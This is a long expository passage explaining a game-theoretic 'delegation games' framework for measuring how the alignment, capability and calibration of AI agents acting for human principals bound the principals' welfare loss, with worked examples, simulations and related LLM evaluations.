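In 1999 the computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou studied how much a group loses when its members act selfishly. Their measure, now known as the price of anarchy, compares the worst Nash equilibrium with the best possible outcome. In an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, 1,000 drivers choose between two roads. The wide road always takes a minute, and the narrow road takes x/1,000 minutes when x drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so all the drivers take it and spend a total of 1,000 minutes. If half of them took each road, the total would be 500 + 250 = 750 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 1,000/750, or 4/3.

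A ratio makes sense for minutes, which have a natural zero. Payoffs don't, and adding 10 to everyone's payoffs would change the ratio without changing the game. Sourbut and colleagues therefore use the difference between the two outcomes. Write w₀ for the agents' welfare in their worst Nash equilibrium and w★ for their maximal welfare. If the agents are perfectly capable individually, their collective capability CC is the share of the gap that they can be relied on to close:

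welfare obtained ≥ w₀ + CC · (w★ − w₀).

For the cars, welfare is 3 when both take the autobahn (w₀) and 4 when they take different roads (w★). Cars with a collective capability of 0.5 reach a welfare of at least 3.5. If they toss a coin to decide who takes the autobahn and keep to the result, they reach 4 and have a collective capability of 1. If they have no shared signal and each randomises separately with the same probability, the best they can do is take the autobahn 80% of the time, which gives a welfare of 3.2 and closes only a fifth of the gap between w₀ and w★.

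The measure starts from the worst equilibrium because agents may need to cooperate to pick a good one. If it started from the best equilibrium, it would not count the two assistants' choice of Tuesday as cooperation.

If the agents make individual mistakes, the starting point becomes w_ε, the lowest welfare that agents with those individual capabilities could end up with. They can then reach at most w_ε + (w★ − w₀), so perfect cooperation doesn't make up for individual mistakes that lower the starting point. Mistakes don't always lower it, though. If car 1 has an individual capability of 0.9 and car 2 has 0.7, the lowest welfare is still 3, because a car that strays onto the beachfront relieves the congestion.

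The definition leaves open how the agents cooperate. They might use commitments, communication, norms, institutions or binding contracts. Because the measure is calculated from the welfare the agents achieve, perfectly capable agents reach their maximal welfare by definition. This does not imply that any particular pair of agents will cooperate, or explain how they could.

### Can the same agent be rational and cooperative?

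The definitions of individual and collective capability conflict if one applies both to the same play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates with a cooperator gets 0.99, but it would have got 1 by defecting. Cooperating is the worse of its two replies, so its individual capability is 0. If both agents cooperate, their collective capability is 1 and their individual capabilities are 0. If both defect, their collective capability is 0 and their individual capabilities are 1. No way of playing the game makes all the scores 1. The same problem arises with the cars, because maximal welfare requires one to take the beachfront while the other is on the autobahn, and the car on the beachfront gets 2 when it could have had 3.

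This matters because Sourbut and colleagues describe what happens when agents are perfect on both measures, and prove that the measures can take any combination of values. They give their answer when discussing how to estimate capability from data. They treat agents acting alone and agents acting together as separate conditions, and point out that observing agents in one doesn't reveal how well they would do in the other. On this reading, individual capability describes how an agent responds when it acts alone, and collective capability describes what the group achieves when its members work together. Two agents can then score 1 on everything if they defect when acting alone and cooperate when they have a way to.

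That removes the contradiction, but it also changes what the scores measure. The formal definition of individual capability refers to the strategy the agent actually plays, whereas the answer requires a second set of strategies. Anyone measuring a real system needs to observe it in both conditions, or to know what it would do in the one they can't observe. They also have to decide what counts as acting alone when the outcome depends on several agents.

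Sourbut and colleagues considered making the means of cooperation part of the game. Their example is a signal that all the agents can see, such as a coin, so that a strategy becomes a rule like "take the autobahn on heads". Because each car does better on the autobahn whatever the coin shows, the two cars would also need something like a binding agreement to follow the coin, which takes effect only if both sign. Signing is then a best reply, so neither car has to act against its own interest. A true Prisoner's Dilemma would then be a game in which no such means exist and defecting is the only sensible choice, and agents that are better at cooperating would not be in one.

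Delegation Games rejects this approach because it mixes collective alignment with collective capability. Giving the agents a new way to cooperate would change the game, which can change the alignment score. The paper's definition keeps the game fixed, so better cooperation counts only as capability. The drawback is that the model leaves out whatever makes the cooperation possible.

### Why perfect agents may still favour the wrong principal

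Suppose the agents have their principals' preferences, are individually rational, and cooperate well enough to reach their own maximal welfare. Sourbut and colleagues could prove only that the outcome is then Pareto optimal for the principals. They had expected perfect alignment and perfect cooperation to guarantee the principals' best outcome.

The outcome must be Pareto optimal for the principals. If another outcome were better for one principal and no worse for the rest, it would also be better for one agent and no worse for the others, because each agent has the same preferences as its principal. The agents' total welfare would then be higher, which is impossible because it is already at its maximum.

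But many outcomes can be Pareto optimal, and the agents may not choose the one that gives the principals the highest welfare. Suppose two assistants have to agree on a morning or an afternoon meeting, and nobody gets anything if they pick different times. Assistant 1 has the same payoffs as its principal. Assistant 2 has its principal's payoffs multiplied by three, which leaves its preferences unchanged and its individual alignment at 1.

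| | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Principal 2 | 2 | 6 |
| **Principals' welfare** | **6** | **5** |
| Assistant 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Assistant 2 | 6 | 18 |
| **Assistants' welfare** | **8** | **11** |

Both times are Nash equilibria, so assistants with perfect individual capability could choose either one. If the assistants also cooperate perfectly, they choose the afternoon, and the principals have a regret of 1. Principal 1 loses more than principal 2 gains when the meeting moves from morning to afternoon, but the assistants' welfare counts principal 2's gain three times. Any multiplier above 1.5 would have the same effect. With a large enough multiplier, the assistants would impose a huge loss on principal 1 for a small gain to principal 2.

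Calibration rules this out. It requires the ratio of the principal's magnitude to the agent's, rᵢ = m̂ᵢ / mᵢ, to be the same for every pair. Here the ratios are 1 and 1/3. When the ratios are equal, the agents' welfare weights the parties in the same proportions as the principals' welfare does, so perfect agents give the principals their maximal welfare. The ratios need not be 1, because multiplying every agent's payoffs by the same number does not change which outcome has the highest total.

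The cars are also badly calibrated. Under the maximum norm, both cars have a magnitude of 3, while passenger 1 has a magnitude of 1 and passenger 2 has 3, so the passenger-to-car ratios are 1/3 and 1. (The paper's appendix prints them the other way round.) If the cars had their passengers' preferences but kept their present magnitudes, they would give passenger 1 three times too much weight. That would do no harm in this game because both passengers like the same outcome best. Calibration doesn't matter when everyone's preferences are identical, since the same outcome is best under any set of positive weights, but people who delegate to AI systems will rarely agree that completely.

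### Does "agent welfare" mean anything?

Calibration depends on the size of the agents' payoffs, but assistant 2, acting alone, would behave the same way whether a payoff were 18 or 6. It is therefore hard to see what the sum of two agents' payoffs could represent, or how the agents could maximise it.

Sourbut and colleagues reply that cooperation can be described without adding up payoffs. It succeeds when it makes some agents better off and none worse off, which depends only on each agent's own preferences. When the agents are perfectly aligned, the same outcomes are Pareto-optimal for them and for their principals, and this can also be stated without referring to welfare.

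A mathematical result connects Pareto optimality to welfare. Any outcome that maximises a weighted sum of payoffs, with positive weights, is Pareto optimal. Earlier theorists, including Menahem Yaari in 1981, showed that a Pareto-optimal outcome also maximises such a sum for some set of weights, though some of the weights may be zero. So if a group of agents settles on a Pareto-optimal outcome, one can describe the group as if it were maximising a weighted sum, even if no agent calculates one. The weights represent how the group trades one agent's gains against another's. They might come from the principals' instructions, from the rates at which goods exchange or from what each agent can produce with its resources, and they need not be fair.

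The converse holds only if the agents can randomise together. Suppose the only outcomes pay two agents (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). The outcome (4, 4) is Pareto optimal because each alternative leaves one agent worse off, but no weights make it the best, because one of the other two always has a weighted average of at least 5. If the agents can choose between those two with a shared coin toss, each gets 5 on average, so (4, 4) is no longer Pareto optimal.

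This reply gives the agents' weights a meaning but makes them hard to determine. If the two assistants choose the afternoon, an observer can infer only that assistant 2's payoffs have a multiplier of at least 1.5. To determine the multiplier exactly, the observer would need to see the assistants choose consistently across many different trade-offs.

The scores still depend on the weights. Suppose the assistants settle on the morning instead. If assistant 2's payoffs are on the same scale as its principal's, the morning has the highest welfare and the assistants' collective capability is 1. If its payoffs are three times as large, the same choice closes only about 59% of the gap from the worst equilibrium, in which both assistants pick their times at random, to the best outcome. Measuring a group's collective capability therefore requires comparing payoffs between agents, although checking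 whether the group has reached a Pareto-optimal outcome does not.

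## How much of the loss comes from each source?

Sourbut and colleagues combine their measures into a limit on how much the principals can lose. Their main theorem adds up three terms: one for agents whose preferences differ from their principals', one for agents that make mistakes or fail to cooperate, and one for miscalibration. The principals' welfare regret is never larger than the sum. If the agents play the strategies σ, then

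ŵ★ − ŵ(σ) ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r̄ [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w★ − w₀)] + R(σ).

The left side is the regret. The first term on the right depends on each agent's individual alignment IAᵢ, the magnitude m̂ᵢ of its principal's payoffs, the number of principals n, and a constant K that depends on the norm.

The expression in square brackets is the most the agents can fall short of their own maximum welfare. Its first term, w₀ − w_ε, is the loss from individual mistakes, and its second is the part of the welfare gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome that the agents fail to close. The factor r̄ converts this shortfall from the agents' units into the principals'. Because the ratios rᵢ = m̂ᵢ/mᵢ can differ, r̄ lies between the smallest and the largest of them, and the remainder R(σ) corrects for using a single conversion rate.

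### Deriving the bound

The proof starts with the principals' payoffs and replaces them with the agents'. Each principal's payoff equals its standardised payoff times its magnitude, plus a central value. The central values cancel when one outcome is subtracted from another, so if ŝ is the outcome with the highest welfare for the principals, their regret is

(1/n) Σ m̂ᵢ [ûᵢ,ν(ŝ) − ûᵢ,ν(σ)].

The next step replaces each principal's standardised payoffs with its agent's. By the definition of individual alignment, the distance between the two lists of payoffs is 2(1 − IAᵢ). The gap at any single outcome is at most K times this distance. The replacement happens twice, at ŝ and at σ. In the worst case, both gaps make the principal's loss look smaller, so the replacement can understate the loss by up to 4K(1 − IAᵢ) times the principal's magnitude.

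Converting the agents' standardised payoffs back into their original units gives Proposition 6:

ŵ★ − ŵ(σ) ≤ (1/n) Σ rᵢ [uᵢ(ŝ) − uᵢ(σ)] + (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ).

The first sum is what the agents lose, by their own payoffs, when they play σ instead of the principals' best outcome, ŝ. Each agent's loss is multiplied by its own conversion rate rᵢ. If every agent had the same rate r̄, the sum would be r̄ times the difference in the agents' welfare between ŝ and σ. That difference is at most w★ − w(σ), because no outcome gives the agents more than w★. By the definition of collective capability, w(σ) is at least w_ε + CC · (w★ − w₀), and substituting this gives the square bracket in the theorem.

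The remainder collects what is left over when the rates differ:

R(σ) = (1/n) Σ (m̂ᵢ − r̄mᵢ) [uᵢ,ν(ŝ) − uᵢ,ν(σ)].

This formula still depends on what the agents play. Proposition 9 replaces it with a limit that doesn't. Set r̄ to the total of the principals' magnitudes divided by the total of the agents'. Then

R(σ) ≤ (2K/n) Σ |m̂ᵢ − r̄mᵢ| · m(μ − uᵢ,ν),

where μ is the imaginary agent that cares only about the agents' total welfare. Each term multiplies two things: how far a pair's magnitudes are from the common rate, and how far the agent's preferences are from μ. The remainder therefore disappears if all the ratios are equal. It also disappears if the agents have identical preferences.

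### The bound for the two cars

Under the maximum norm, K is 1, because the norm is itself the largest gap at any outcome. The passengers' magnitudes are 1 and 3, and the cars' alignments are 1/3 and 5/6. The misalignment term is therefore

(4/2) × (1 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/6) = 7/3.

In an example in the paper's appendix, the cars have individual capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and a collective capability of 0.5. Mistakes of this size don't reduce the cars' worst-case welfare, which stays at 3, so the bracket is 0 + 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 0.5. The common rate is (1 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 2/3, so the second term is 1/3.

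The common rate times each car's magnitude is 2/3 × 3 = 2, which differs from its passenger's magnitude by 1. Each car's preferences are 2/3 away from μ. The limit on the remainder is therefore (2/2) × (1 × 2/3 + 1 × 2/3) = 4/3.

| Source | Largest contribution |
|---|---|
| Individual misalignment | 7/3 |
| Mistakes and failed cooperation | 1/3 |
| Miscalibration | 4/3 |
| **Total** | **4** |

The worst outcome for the passengers is BB, where both cars take the beachfront and the regret is 3.5, so a limit of 4 on regret rules out no outcome.

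The appendix also calculates the possible regret directly from the cars' strategies. It adds up welfare instead of averaging it, so the cars' maximum is 8 and a collective capability of 0.5 guarantees them at least 7. If car 1 takes the autobahn with probability p₁ and car 2 with probability p₂, their total welfare is 8p₁ + 8p₂ − 10p₁p₂. The appendix looks at the strategies that make this exactly 7 and finds that the passengers' total regret is between 0.875 and 4.5, or between about 0.44 and 2.25 on average. (The strategies satisfy p₂ = (8p₁ − 7)/(10p₁ − 8). The appendix prints the denominator as 10p₁ − 4.)

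But "at least 7" also allows the cars to reach 8 by choosing BA, the passengers' favourite outcome, which leaves no regret. The average regret can therefore be anything from 0 to 2.25. It is highest when car 1 always takes the autobahn and car 2 takes it half the time.

The individual capabilities do not affect this range. If car 1 took the autobahn at least 90% of the time and car 2 at least 70%, as their individual capabilities require, their average welfare could not exceed 3.3. That is below the 3.5 that their collective capability guarantees, so the conditions for acting alone and acting together must be separate in this example.

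Most of the difference between the regret of 2.25 and the bound of 4 comes from the misalignment term. The proof counts each pair's largest disagreement twice, once at the passengers' best outcome and once at the strategies the cars play. Car 1's largest disagreement with its passenger occurs only at BA, and Car 2's only at AB, where Car 2's payoffs overstate its passenger's loss. With the strategies that produce a regret of 2.25, replacing the passengers' payoffs with the cars' understates the loss by only 11/12, less than half of the 7/3 that the bound allows.

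### When the bound is informative

A bound on regret is useful only if it is lower than the maximum regret that the principals' payoffs allow. Under the maximum norm, with the midpoint as the central value, the difference between a principal's best and worst payoffs is twice that principal's magnitude, m̂ᵢ. Regret therefore cannot exceed (2/n) Σ m̂ᵢ. The misalignment term alone is below this limit only if the agents' average alignment, weighted by their principals' magnitudes, is above 0.5.

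The cars' weighted average is about 0.71, which leaves little room for the other two terms. If both cars had an alignment of 0.95, the misalignment term would fall from 7/3 to 0.4. Equal ratios would also remove the remainder. The theorem can then give a useful guarantee, but only if the agents' preferences are already close to their principals'.

The sizes of the terms also depend on the norm. With the Euclidean norm and the mean as the central value, the three terms for the cars are about 2.6, 0.3 and 1.6, and their total rises from 4 to about 4.5.

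The Euclidean norm loosens the bounds more in larger games because it adds up squared differences over every outcome, so a principal's magnitude grows with the number of outcomes. A principal whose payoffs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 can lose at most 1. But that principal's misalignment term falls below 1 only when the agent's alignment is above about 0.74 with 10 outcomes, or about 0.97 with 1,000. This is consistent with the paper's simulations, in which the bounds are looser in larger games.

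Averaging the squares instead of adding them leaves the bound unchanged. The magnitudes get smaller, but K gets larger by the same factor, and the bound depends on their product.

K also grows if the norm gives some outcomes very little weight. For example, if an outcome has a weight of 1 in 10,000 under a weighted Euclidean norm, the agent and the principal can disagree greatly about it while their lists stay close together, and K has to be about 100 to allow for this. Someone could raise an agent's alignment score by giving little weight to the outcomes on which it disagrees with its principal, but that would weaken the guarantee that comes with the score.

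Because the bound holds for every norm, anyone who knows the payoffs can calculate it with several norms and use the lowest result.

### Why the terms are not shares of the loss

The three terms add up to an upper limit on the loss, which is usually larger than the loss itself. If the cars choose BA, the passengers lose nothing, but the misalignment term is still 7/3 because it depends only on the payoffs. The table above therefore doesn't show that misalignment causes 7/12 of the passengers' loss.

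The proof contains an exact equation before it replaces any quantity with its worst case. At AA, where both cars take the autobahn, the passengers' regret is 2.5. Of this, 7/6 comes from the difference between the passengers' standardised payoffs and the cars', and 4/3 comes from the cars' own losses, converted into the passengers' units. But dividing the 4/3 between failed cooperation and miscalibration requires choosing r̄, which can be anything from 1/3 to 1.

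| Common rate r̄ | Misalignment | Failed cooperation | Miscalibration | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 7/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2/3 | 7/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 7/6 | 1 | 1/3 | 2.5 |

The total loss is the same in every row, and nothing in the game is a reason to prefer one division to another. Any of these rates gives a valid bound, but the choice between them matters a great deal when deciding who or what is to blame.

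Another way to attribute a loss is to measure how much of it fixing a particular fault would remove. If car 1 had its passenger's payoffs, the outcome would change from AA to BA and the passengers would recover the whole 2.5. If the cars instead kept their payoffs and tossed a coin to decide which one took the autobahn, the passengers' regret would fall to 1, a recovery of 1.5. These recoveries add up to 4, more than the 2.5 lost, because the coin toss can't improve the outcome once car 1 is aligned.

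The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a joint gain or loss, handles this overlap by averaging what each repair recovers over the two possible orders. Aligning car 1 recovers 2.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its share is 1.75. The coin toss recovers 1.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is 0.75. The shares now add up to 2.5.

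*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) studies how to divide a team's inefficiency among its members when they make a series of decisions together. It shows that the Shapley value doesn't always give an agent an incentive to perform better, and that an alternative, the Banzhaf index, can assign agents too much blame. Attribution also requires knowing what the agents would have done after each repair. Theorem 1 doesn't require this, which is an advantage if the aim is to guarantee that a loss stays small.

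Exact results are possible for narrower questions. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) considers principals who each report their preferences to a proxy, which then plays for them. A principal can gain by misreporting only if a different report would make the proxy choose a better action. The paper proves that the largest possible gain equals the gap between the proxy's result under a truthful report and the best result any report could produce.

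A cruder bound would compare the proxy's action with the best possible action, including actions that no report could make the proxy take. In 60,000 random games with private information, the exact gap was smaller than the cruder bound 58% of the time, and the exact gap averaged 1.17 while the cruder bound averaged 1.64. But this equation covers only what one principal could gain by changing its report, not how much all the principals lose together.

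### Which conditions are necessary?

Sourbut and colleagues conclude that solving alignment and capability, both individual and collective, is in general necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. Sufficiency follows from the theorem because, if the agents are perfectly aligned with their principals, make no individual mistakes, cooperate perfectly and are calibrated, every term on the right-hand side is zero, and so is the regret.

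The conditions are necessary only to guarantee a good outcome. Particular games can turn out well without them, as when car 2 disagrees with its passenger about an outcome that never happens. But whichever condition fails, the principals lose in some games even though the others hold. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows this for cooperation, and the two assistants who choose the afternoon show it for calibration. The same is true of alignment, because an agent with the opposite of its principal's preferences can competently bring about the principal's worst outcome.

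Collective alignment is different. Agents that disagree with one another can still reach their maximal welfare if they cooperate, and their principals need have no regret. Disagreement among the principals instead limits how good the best outcome can be. Proposition 7 puts a limit on the gap between ideal welfare, w₊, and maximal welfare:

w₊ − w★ ≤ (K/n)(1 − CA) Σ mᵢ.

The proof replaces each player's standardised payoff at their favourite outcome with the value of μ there. The error is at most K times the player's distance from μ. Since μ is highest at the outcome that maximises total welfare, that outcome must come close to giving everyone their best payoff if the players are all close to μ.

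The result applies to both agents and principals. For the cars, it gives (1/2) × (2/3) × 6 = 2, which equals the gap between their ideal welfare of 6 and their maximal welfare of 4. For the passengers, it gives (1/2) × 0.375 × 4 = 0.75, although the true gap is zero because both passengers like BA best.

The principals' welfare can fall short of their ideal by at most the sum of the limits from Theorem 1 and Proposition 7, where Proposition 7 uses the principals' collective alignment. Better agents can reduce only the part covered by Theorem 1. In the example of the morning or afternoon meeting, the principals' ideal welfare is 8 and their maximal welfare is 6. No pair of assistants could make up the difference, because the principals want different times.

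### How small mistakes can destroy almost all welfare

Slight misalignment, or slightly imperfect cooperation or calibration, adds only a little to the bound. Small shortfalls in individual capability can do much more harm when there are several agents. A single agent with a capability of 0.9 is guaranteed to get at least 90% of the way from its worst available payoff to its best, but Lemma 5 shows that several agents with capabilities just below 1 can end up with almost nothing.

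The following game is a version of the example in the proof. Each agent has three options, and the first number in each cell is for agent 1.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 1, 1 | 0.01, 0.9 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0.9, 0.01 | 0.009, 0.009 | 0.01, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0.01 | 0, 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to play A, which gives each a payoff of 1, the highest in the game. If both play B instead, each gets 0.009. With agent 2 still playing B, agent 1 could have got 0.01 from A or 0 from C, so it gets 90% of the available range and its individual capability is 0.9. The same is true of agent 2, yet their welfare falls from 1 to 0.009.

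Each agent's mistake reduces its own payoff very little but takes away almost all of the other agent's. When agent 2 switches from A to B, the most that agent 1 can get falls from 1 to 0.01. Capability doesn't reflect this loss because it measures how much an agent gets out of what the other agents' choices leave available. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number makes the loss larger. The agents could also have capabilities of 0.999 instead of 0.9 if the payoffs changed to match.

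Perfect cooperation does not improve the guarantee here, because even the worst equilibrium is the best outcome. If the agents are perfectly aligned and calibrated, the principals suffer the same loss.

Many games are less fragile. Sourbut and colleagues give a condition that limits the damage, based on *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games* by Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues. Awasthi and colleagues studied when an equilibrium is a good prediction of what players will do. It may be a poor one if strategies that are almost best replies can differ greatly from those in a true equilibrium.

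A game is (ε, Δ)-robust if all the strategies open to agents with mistakes of size ε lie within a distance Δ of a Nash equilibrium. The distance measures how much the probabilities of the agents' choices differ. In such a game,

w₀ − w_ε ≤ (2Δ/n) Σ (highest payoff of agent i − lowest payoff of agent i).

If Δ is 0.01 and two agents have payoffs from 0 to 1, mistakes can lower their worst-case welfare by at most 0.02. In the game above, both agents playing B is as far as possible from both playing A, so Δ is 1 and the formula allows a loss of 2, which is more than the agents have to lose.

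For games with several equilibria, *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010) distinguishes a strong version of the condition, in which all the near-equilibria lie close to one particular equilibrium, from a weaker version, in which each lies close to some equilibrium. The weaker version is enough here. The bound measures the loss from w₀, the welfare in the worst equilibrium, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium the agents are near.

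This condition may not give a useful guarantee even for a game where mistakes do little harm. With individual capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the cars can leave the autobahn up to 10% and 30% of the time, so Δ is 0.3. The formula then allows their welfare to fall by 3.6, although equilibrium welfare is only 3 and their mistakes don't lower it at all. The formula doesn't account for whether a mistake hurts the other agent, as in the game above, or helps it by relieving congestion. Sourbut and colleagues expect tighter limits for games with more structure, and cite work by Tim Roughgarden (2015) that bounds the price of anarchy in many settings even when players are not perfectly rational.

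## Do simulations support the theory, and can the measures be estimated?

Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on the principals' loss, but the actual loss is often far smaller. To see how principals fare in typical games, Sourbut and colleagues generated random delegation games and calculated the principals' welfare in each.

### How the simulations work

The program that generates the games first draws a list of payoffs for each principal from a normal distribution, scales each list to a random magnitude between 0.5 and 1.5, and adjusts the lists until the principals' collective alignment has the required value. It then draws payoffs for each agent and adjusts them until the agent has the required alignment with its principal.

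The program finds every outcome that agents with the given capabilities could produce and averages the principals' welfare over those outcomes, without simulating agents that reason or learn. An outcome is included if the agents' welfare lies between w_ε + CC · (w★ − w₀) and w_ε + (w★ − w₀).

For two cars that make no individual mistakes and have a collective capability of 0, this range runs from 3 to 4. Outcomes AA, AB and BA qualify, and the passengers' average welfare over them is 3.5. With any higher collective capability, AA no longer qualifies and the average rises to 4.

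The simulations cover only pure strategies, because there was no practical way to find every mixed near-equilibrium in larger games. As a result, w₀ is undefined in games with no pure equilibrium, such as the coin-matching game. In other games the worst equilibrium is mixed, as when two assistants pick meeting times at random, and leaving it out makes w₀ too high.

### What the simulations found

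In the main simulation, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' average welfare rose with each of the four measures.

Alignment mattered more than capability, which they put down to how easy it is to coordinate in a small game. Collective alignment also set a ceiling, which better agents can't raise. (As evidence that alignment matters more, the paper cites the gentler slope of the welfare curve for individual alignment. A gentler slope would normally suggest the opposite, so this may be a slip for individual capability.)

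They then repeated the simulations for games with about 10, 100 and 1,000 outcomes, holding the other measures at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, with 10 games per step. Welfare depended on each measure in much the same way, but the bounds were looser in larger games and when the other measures were low.

With alignment at 0.9 and payoffs drawn this way, the misalignment term alone is a little over a third of the gap between a typical principal's best and worst payoffs when there are ten outcomes, and about twice that gap when there are 1,000.

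Sourbut and colleagues used a separate set of 100,000 simulated games to show the effect of miscalibration. They plotted the principals' regret against the agents' regret and total misalignment. When the ratio of the principal's magnitude to the agent's is 1 for all four pairs, the principals have no regret if their agents are perfectly aligned and reach their maximal welfare. When the ratio is 1.4 or 2 for one pair and 1 for the others, the principals can lose welfare even with such agents.

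When the ratio is 2, the agents' welfare gives that principal half the weight it should. Perfect agents can therefore favour the wrong outcome, as the two assistants did when they chose the afternoon.

### What random games can and cannot show

Theorem 1 has a proof, so a simulated game that broke its bound would only have revealed a mistake in the proof or the code. The simulations show how far the loss usually falls below the bound, though that gap depends on which games are typical.

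Random payoffs rarely have the patterns that cause the worst losses. For instance, they would almost never produce the step-by-step undercutting of the Traveller's Dilemma. The simulations therefore can't show that near-perfect agreement is usually enough in practice, or that alignment matters more than capability in real traffic or negotiations.

### Estimating the measures from observations

In the simulations, every payoff is known in advance, but someone studying real agents has to estimate the measures from what the agents do. Sourbut and colleagues consider an observer who has a sample of outcomes and knows what each one was worth to every agent and principal.

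The observer can then estimate alignment fairly easily by calculating the usual score from only the outcomes in the sample. The estimate can be wrong if the sample leaves out an outcome that matters, such as AB for car 2. With only two distinct outcomes, the score is always 0 or 1 unless one of the players is indifferent between them.

Capability is much harder to estimate, because the observer may never see what the agents could have achieved instead. Proposition 8 assumes that no payoff is negative and that the observer sees the agents acting both alone and together. If the sample eventually covers everything the agents do in each condition, then

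CC ≤ (lowest welfare seen when acting together) / (highest welfare seen when acting together).

To estimate an agent's individual capability, the observer divides each payoff the agent obtained by the best payoff observed for that agent when the other agents made the same choices. The lowest of these ratios in the sample is an upper limit on the agent's capability.

The first limit holds because the welfare of agents acting together lies between w_ε + CC · (w★ − w₀) and w_ε + (w★ − w₀). The ratio of the lower bound to the upper bound is CC when w_ε is 0. A positive w_ε raises both bounds by the same amount, which moves the ratio towards 1.

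For the cars, w_ε is 3 and the gap is 1. If their collective capability is 0.5, the limit is 3.5/4, or 0.875. If they can't cooperate at all, their collective capability is 0, but the limit is still 0.75. Adding 10 to every payoff would raise that limit to about 0.93 without changing their capability.

Small samples also push the estimates up. After one observation, the lowest and highest observed welfare are the same, so the estimate is 1. Consistent behavior has the same effect. Two cars that always crowd onto the autobahn have a welfare of 3 every time, so their estimated collective capability is 1 although the true value is 0.

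Another problem with an upper limit on capability is that Theorem 1 requires a lower limit to guarantee that the principals lose little. Putting an overestimate of capability into the theorem makes the largest possible loss look smaller than it is.

Sourbut and colleagues tested the estimates on 100 random games of various sizes and plotted the average error for games with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. The researchers leave open whether stronger assumptions or a different set-up would improve the capability estimates.

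### Why deployed AI systems are harder to measure

In these experiments the observer knows every agent's payoffs. Nobody knows a language model's payoffs, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that we can't infer them from behaviour alone. The number of outcomes also makes the measures hard to estimate. Two agents with 100 options each produce 10,000 outcomes, the most tested in the experiment, and a negotiation in ordinary language has far more.

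The observer also needs to know what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Researchers can rerun the same situation in a laboratory, but this takes many runs. *The Hot Mess of AI* generally used at least 30 samples per question just to measure how consistent a model's errors were, on tasks with a known target.

Narrower quantities are easier to estimate. One is the most a principal can gain by misreporting to its proxy. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* shows that calculating this gain exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. But one can estimate it by giving the proxy different reports and observing what it does, which requires knowing the principal's payoffs but not the proxy's. The paper applied this method to language models from five providers, with a cap on what they could do for the principal. With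 every model, the principal could gain by exaggerating.

### Separate tests of alignment and capability

Other researchers avoid the problem of unknown payoffs by setting tasks with a known goal. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models work out what a user wants. A simulated user makes a vague request, and the model can ask questions before committing to a task. With the vaguest requests, the 14 models on average ranked the right task first among 15 candidates only 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for coding.

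The models were about equally good at the shopping tasks when they had full instructions, scoring from 81% to 88%. But they differed widely in how highly they ranked the right task, with scores from 0.28 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other two areas, capability accounted for 43% and 50% of the variation between models, and a component unrelated to capability accounted for 39% in both. These shares are rough because they come from only 14 models.

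Mavali and colleagues also found that capability was a poor guide to alignment. Qwen-3.6-35B solved 31% of their original tasks, less than half as many as GPT-5.5, but had the higher alignment score.

It is less clear that Dai and colleagues measured alignment in the delegation game's sense. When the models read conversations that human assistants had held with the simulated user, instead of holding their own, their median accuracy on a set of shopping tasks rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models' main weakness seems to be in asking useful questions, which looks like a lack of capability. But an agent that sets out to do the wrong task, for whatever reason, is also acting on the wrong payoffs, and on that view it is misaligned.

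Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate what a model can't do from what it doesn't do. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. The researchers also tested how accurately it measured a block when that was its only task. From those errors they simulated the tower it would build if it measured just as carefully in the full task. The score is

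(actual result − random result) / (result predicted from the model's abilities − random result).

Most models scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took fewer measurements than they did when measuring was the whole task. Individual capability can't isolate this shortfall because it compares the agent's result with the best available result, not the best the agent could achieve. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the method still works for any task that has a known goal and can be divided into parts. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds evidence from inside the model by checking whether its activations contain information relevant to the goal.

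### Observing agents alone and together

Proposition 8 requires observations of the same agents in both conditions. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, collected similar observations of 32 models solving small mazes. Each model first solved mazes alone, both with a full map and with two partial maps that together showed the whole maze. Then two copies of the model each received one of the partial maps and had to agree on every move.

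Nearly all the models did worse in pairs. In one conversation, one copy gave positions as row then column, while the other read them as column then row. The copies had the same goal, so conflicting interests can't explain the drop. The experiment therefore measures how well agents coordinate, but not how well they overcome a disagreement. "Alone" also has a different meaning in this experiment, because a model solving a maze by itself has no other agent to respond to.

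Other results suggest that individual and collective capability differ in practice as well as in theory. *Compositional RL* (2026) compared ways of training models to reason together. One existing method nearly tied for the best solo score among the baselines but produced the weakest collaborator overall. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from different providers play competitive games similarly but differ in how they cooperate. It did not test whether this holds in natural-language negotiations.

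### A negotiation with known payoffs

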